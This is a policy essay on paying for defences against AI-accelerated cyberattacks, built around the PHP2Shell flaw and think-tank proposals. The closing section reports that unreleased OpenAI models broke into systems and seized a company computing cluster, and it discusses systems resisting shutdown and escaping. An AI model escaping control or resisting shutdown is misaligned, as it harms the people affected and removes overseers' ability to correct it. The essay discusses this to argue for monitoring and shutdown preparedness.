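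At least one attacker may not have needed the leak. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that one of its decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the release. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned about it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the 45 minutes after the announcement, and millions by the next day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by then. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than it had expected.

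### What happened after the patch

The first confirmed successful attacks hit decoy servers on the weekend after the release. The US cyber agency CISA then gave federal agencies three days to protect themselves (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). A security company linked a reported break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but the report proved doubtful and the company withdrew the claim.

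The Israeli security firm Dream found better evidence of real harm. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the firm found that a suspected China-linked attacker had taken full control of 25 servers, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, about 5,000 of which revealed their software version, and narrowed those to 240 targets in four countries. The attacker's machines had Anthropic's Claude Code installed and a hacking tool set up to use Chinese AI models. This suggests that AI helped but doesn't show that the attack would have failed without it.

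Those firewalls ran PHP 8.0.30, but the official fix covered only version 8.2 and later, so their owners could not install the new PHP release themselves and had to rely on the firewall's manufacturer. Owners of other products first had to find out whether they were affected. Five days after the release, Cisco and Oracle were still adding to their lists of affected products or investigating others.

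Many systems may never get the patch. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might go unpatched. A consultant told Alspach that large organisations patch immediately and small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget would suffer most.

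The repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them left over from the original repair. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same attack route. A defender who installed the October update promptly still had more to do a month later.

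By December, people in cybersecurity were asking whether they had overreacted, the question Irei (2026) takes up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The shutdowns and rapid patching probably prevented some break-ins. But the attacks were also difficult. According to a computer scientist whose explanation Tsai links to, an attacker has to reach the same slot on a server repeatedly, which is hard on a busy website because other requests keep changing the order. If so, defenders were partly lucky, and the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

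PHP2Shell is strong evidence that finding a flaw can be much quicker than repairing it everywhere. It is weaker evidence about how much damage the delay in repairs causes, because few victims have come forward and some may not know anyone broke in.

### Ways to pay before anyone is certain

Spending is easiest to justify when it would be worthwhile even if AI turns out to pose little danger. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says one of its tests for a policy is whether it would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks of automated AI research never materialise.

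Suppose the hospital's $2 million upgrade would save $1.5 million from ordinary break-ins and breakdowns. Preventing AI-related damage then has to justify only the other $500,000. Even if late protection were worthless, a 22% chance of preventing $2.3 million of that damage would justify the remaining cost. Cleaner indoor air has the same advantage because it reduces ordinary flu as well as any engineered disease.

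A government can also sign an advance purchase contract, promising to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or is in short supply. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The buyer pays little if nobody delivers, and the manufacturer can invest knowing it will have a customer. A government could make a similar promise to buy secure controllers for water utilities. But it should pay more for early delivery, as the vaccine purchases of 2020 showed.

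Standing capacity is useful for more than vaccines. Suppose a group of hospitals keeps installers on contract, and this cuts the lead time for new computers from 18 months to six. In the single-attack example, the chance of finishing in time rises from 22% to 61%. If the attack would cause $10 million of damage, the shorter lead time is worth up to $3.8 million to each hospital.

PHP is an example of a project with too little of this capacity. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and resources. Between July and the October release, the team published 15 flaws and also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help the team sort reports, but they also help outsiders send more. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the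 Foundation now wants companies that run on PHP to pay for its security. Hiring and training reviewers before the next flaw would probably save more time than hiring them afterwards.

### Money that a test result releases

Some spending can wait for a signal. A legislature could approve a fund now and release it automatically when an AI model passes an agreed test, which avoids a political argument during the emergency. But the signal has to come early enough. If officials wait until a frontier model can carry out the attack, an open-weight model may be able to do the same four to seven months later. The fund could then pay for firewalls and patching teams, but it would be too late to start a replacement that takes 18 months.

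To finish in time, the hospital would have to order its computers 11 to 14 months before the frontier reached the dangerous level. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that is three to four doublings earlier. If the dangerous level is a time horizon of 167 hours, the fund should release the money when the time horizon reaches between 11 and 20 hours. Public models had already reached 27 hours in November 2026. On these assumptions, an automatic trigger for the computers would be useless because it would already have gone off.

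The danger level is only a guess, but the calculation helps sort projects. A project that takes a few weeks can wait for a test result, but one that takes longer than the warning time has to start before the result is known.

A trigger also needs an independent tester and a test that developers can't easily train for. If one test is unreliable, the law could require two out of three tests to agree, although waiting for the extra result would use up some of the warning time.

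### What the think tanks would fund

IFP, CSIS, RAND and Carnegie have each proposed ways to prepare, and their proposals would shorten different delays.

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials. Its earlier plan for that budget included 184 staff, some of whom would work inside AI companies so that the government would learn about new abilities sooner. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, preventing nine deaths a year would justify the $84 million. But learning sooner would help protect a hospital only if someone had money to act on the information.

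CAISI would also write guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. If a system crossed a risk threshold, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power from automated AI research to resilience, safety work and wider use of existing AI. This could speed up defences that need software engineers. It would do less for a ventilation project, which needs workers who can install ducts. IFP argues that planning for such a shift should start now, but doesn't claim that today's progress already justifies one.

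*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, focuses more on repairs. It urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. It also calls on Congress to fund help for open-source developers, smaller businesses and utilities, and on the executive branch to help decide which flaws people should repair first. The cost would depend on what Congress approves.

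PHP2Shell supports those priorities. Open-source developers had too few people to fix the flaw quickly, and small businesses were expected to be slow to install the fix. A few months is a realistic target for updating supported software and putting old machines behind a firewall. Replacing industrial equipment would take longer, so utilities would need several years of funding.

CSIS also supports a 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models. The review would give defenders at most about one more month, and only against attackers who have to wait for the release. That would help a lot if a team needs 71 days to repair a program, but it would make little difference to a hospital that needs 18 months.

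Jackson, writing for RAND, argues more broadly for resilience as a hedge. If AI incidents stay small, resilience protects profits, and if they spread through infrastructure, an organisation's survival may depend on it. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however good their safety devices are. On this view, the most important delay is recovery time. A company can shorten it by keeping backups and practising how to work without its AI systems, and the main cost is often staff time.

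In Carnegie's paper, Pendleton and colleagues want to prevent a delay that is still avoidable by putting safeguards in place before utilities and other operators build AI so deeply into their systems that changing it becomes prohibitively expensive. For instance, a water utility buying an AI control system could require a manual override in the contract, because adding one later might mean replacing the system. For new equipment, this is probably the cheapest of the four recommendations to follow, but it does nothing for the old controllers the utility already has.

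| Proposal | Cost | Delay it would shorten |
|---|---|---|
| IFP: expand CAISI | At least $84 million a year | Noticing a new danger and deciding what to do |
| CSIS: fund repairs for weaker organisations | Whatever Congress approves | Making and installing repairs |
| Jackson: build resilience at every level | Spread across firms and governments | Recovering after an incident |
| Pendleton and colleagues: build safeguards in early | Lower now than after installation | Replacing unsafe AI systems later |

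The hospital would gain most from the repair money, but the expanded CAISI would be more useful for dangers nobody has identified yet.

### The case for waiting

Waiting has advantages. A planner may learn that the danger is smaller than it looked or comes from somewhere else. Britain's preparations for influenza, for example, were a poor fit for Covid. AI may also make defences cheaper, in which case early buyers will have paid too much.

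In the example with monthly losses, delaying the 18-month project by six months adds about 4.9 months of expected exposure, which costs $490,000. Waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the $2 million price by more than about a quarter. It could also be worthwhile if AI shortened the work, and the hospital would finish sooner by waiting if the project then took less than 12 months.

AI could plausibly shorten work that consists mainly of writing and checking software. CSIS expects it to speed up monitoring and some repairs, but notes that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings. CSIS also cites warnings that AI-written code introduces new weaknesses more than 10% of the time. The PHP Foundation still has a person work on every patch. AI is less likely to shorten the time it takes to replace a hospital scanner, which involves a factory, a safety certificate and an installer.

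Better information can be worth even more than a lower price. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the danger is real, and a test in six months will settle the question. The hospital has three options:

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Commit the full $2 million now | About −$30,000 |
| Wait six months, then buy only if the danger is real | About $720,000 |
| Spend $200,000 on surveys and design now, then decide | About $870,000 |

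Waiting is much better than committing everything, but the third option is better still. The surveys and design fill the first six months of the project, so if the danger is real, the hospital finishes as early as if it had committed everything at the start. If the danger isn't real, the hospital loses only $200,000.

This answers much of the case for waiting, but only for projects that can be divided into stages. A factory is harder to divide than a computer upgrade, although a government can still choose a site and get permits before building. The example also assumes that the test will give a clear answer on time. If it doesn't, waiting delays the start without reducing the uncertainty.

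Planners may prepare for the wrong threat, which is a reason to favour measures with several uses. Working backups, for example, help after a fire, a criminal attack or a failed software update. When two projects cost the same and the planner can't tell which threat will come first, the more general project is usually the better purchase.

### What preparedness can't cover

All these calculations assume that there will be some time to respond. IFP considers a future in which automated research produces jumps as large as Mythos every week or every day. If the average wait fell from 12 months to one month, a repair that takes 71 days would have about a 10% chance of being ready in time, and an 18-month project would have almost none. Only defences already in place would help against the first attacks. New projects could still limit later damage, but they might be out of date before they were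 finished.

Several shocks at once would also defeat plans that work for each one separately. If two dangers arrive independently and each defence has a 61% chance of being ready, the chance that both are ready is only 37%. It would be lower if both defences needed the same engineers. A hospital may plan to send patients to its neighbour during a cyberattack, but that plan fails if a pandemic has already filled the neighbour's beds.

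Governments can reduce this problem by keeping some staff and money uncommitted. But no reserve can cover every combination of disasters, and a very large one would take people away from useful work in ordinary years.

Loss of control over AI systems is even harder to prepare for. IFP points to the July 2026 break-ins by unreleased OpenAI models, which also took over one of the company's own computing clusters. Secure computers and backups would help a hospital against such an attack just as they would against a criminal gang, but they would not give OpenAI back control of its models. A system that kept running could use what it had learned to try again.

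Preparedness can provide more time by limiting the damage from early failures. Stopping a highly capable system that resists control would require reliable ways to monitor it and shut it down, and developers would need these to work before giving the system a chance to escape.
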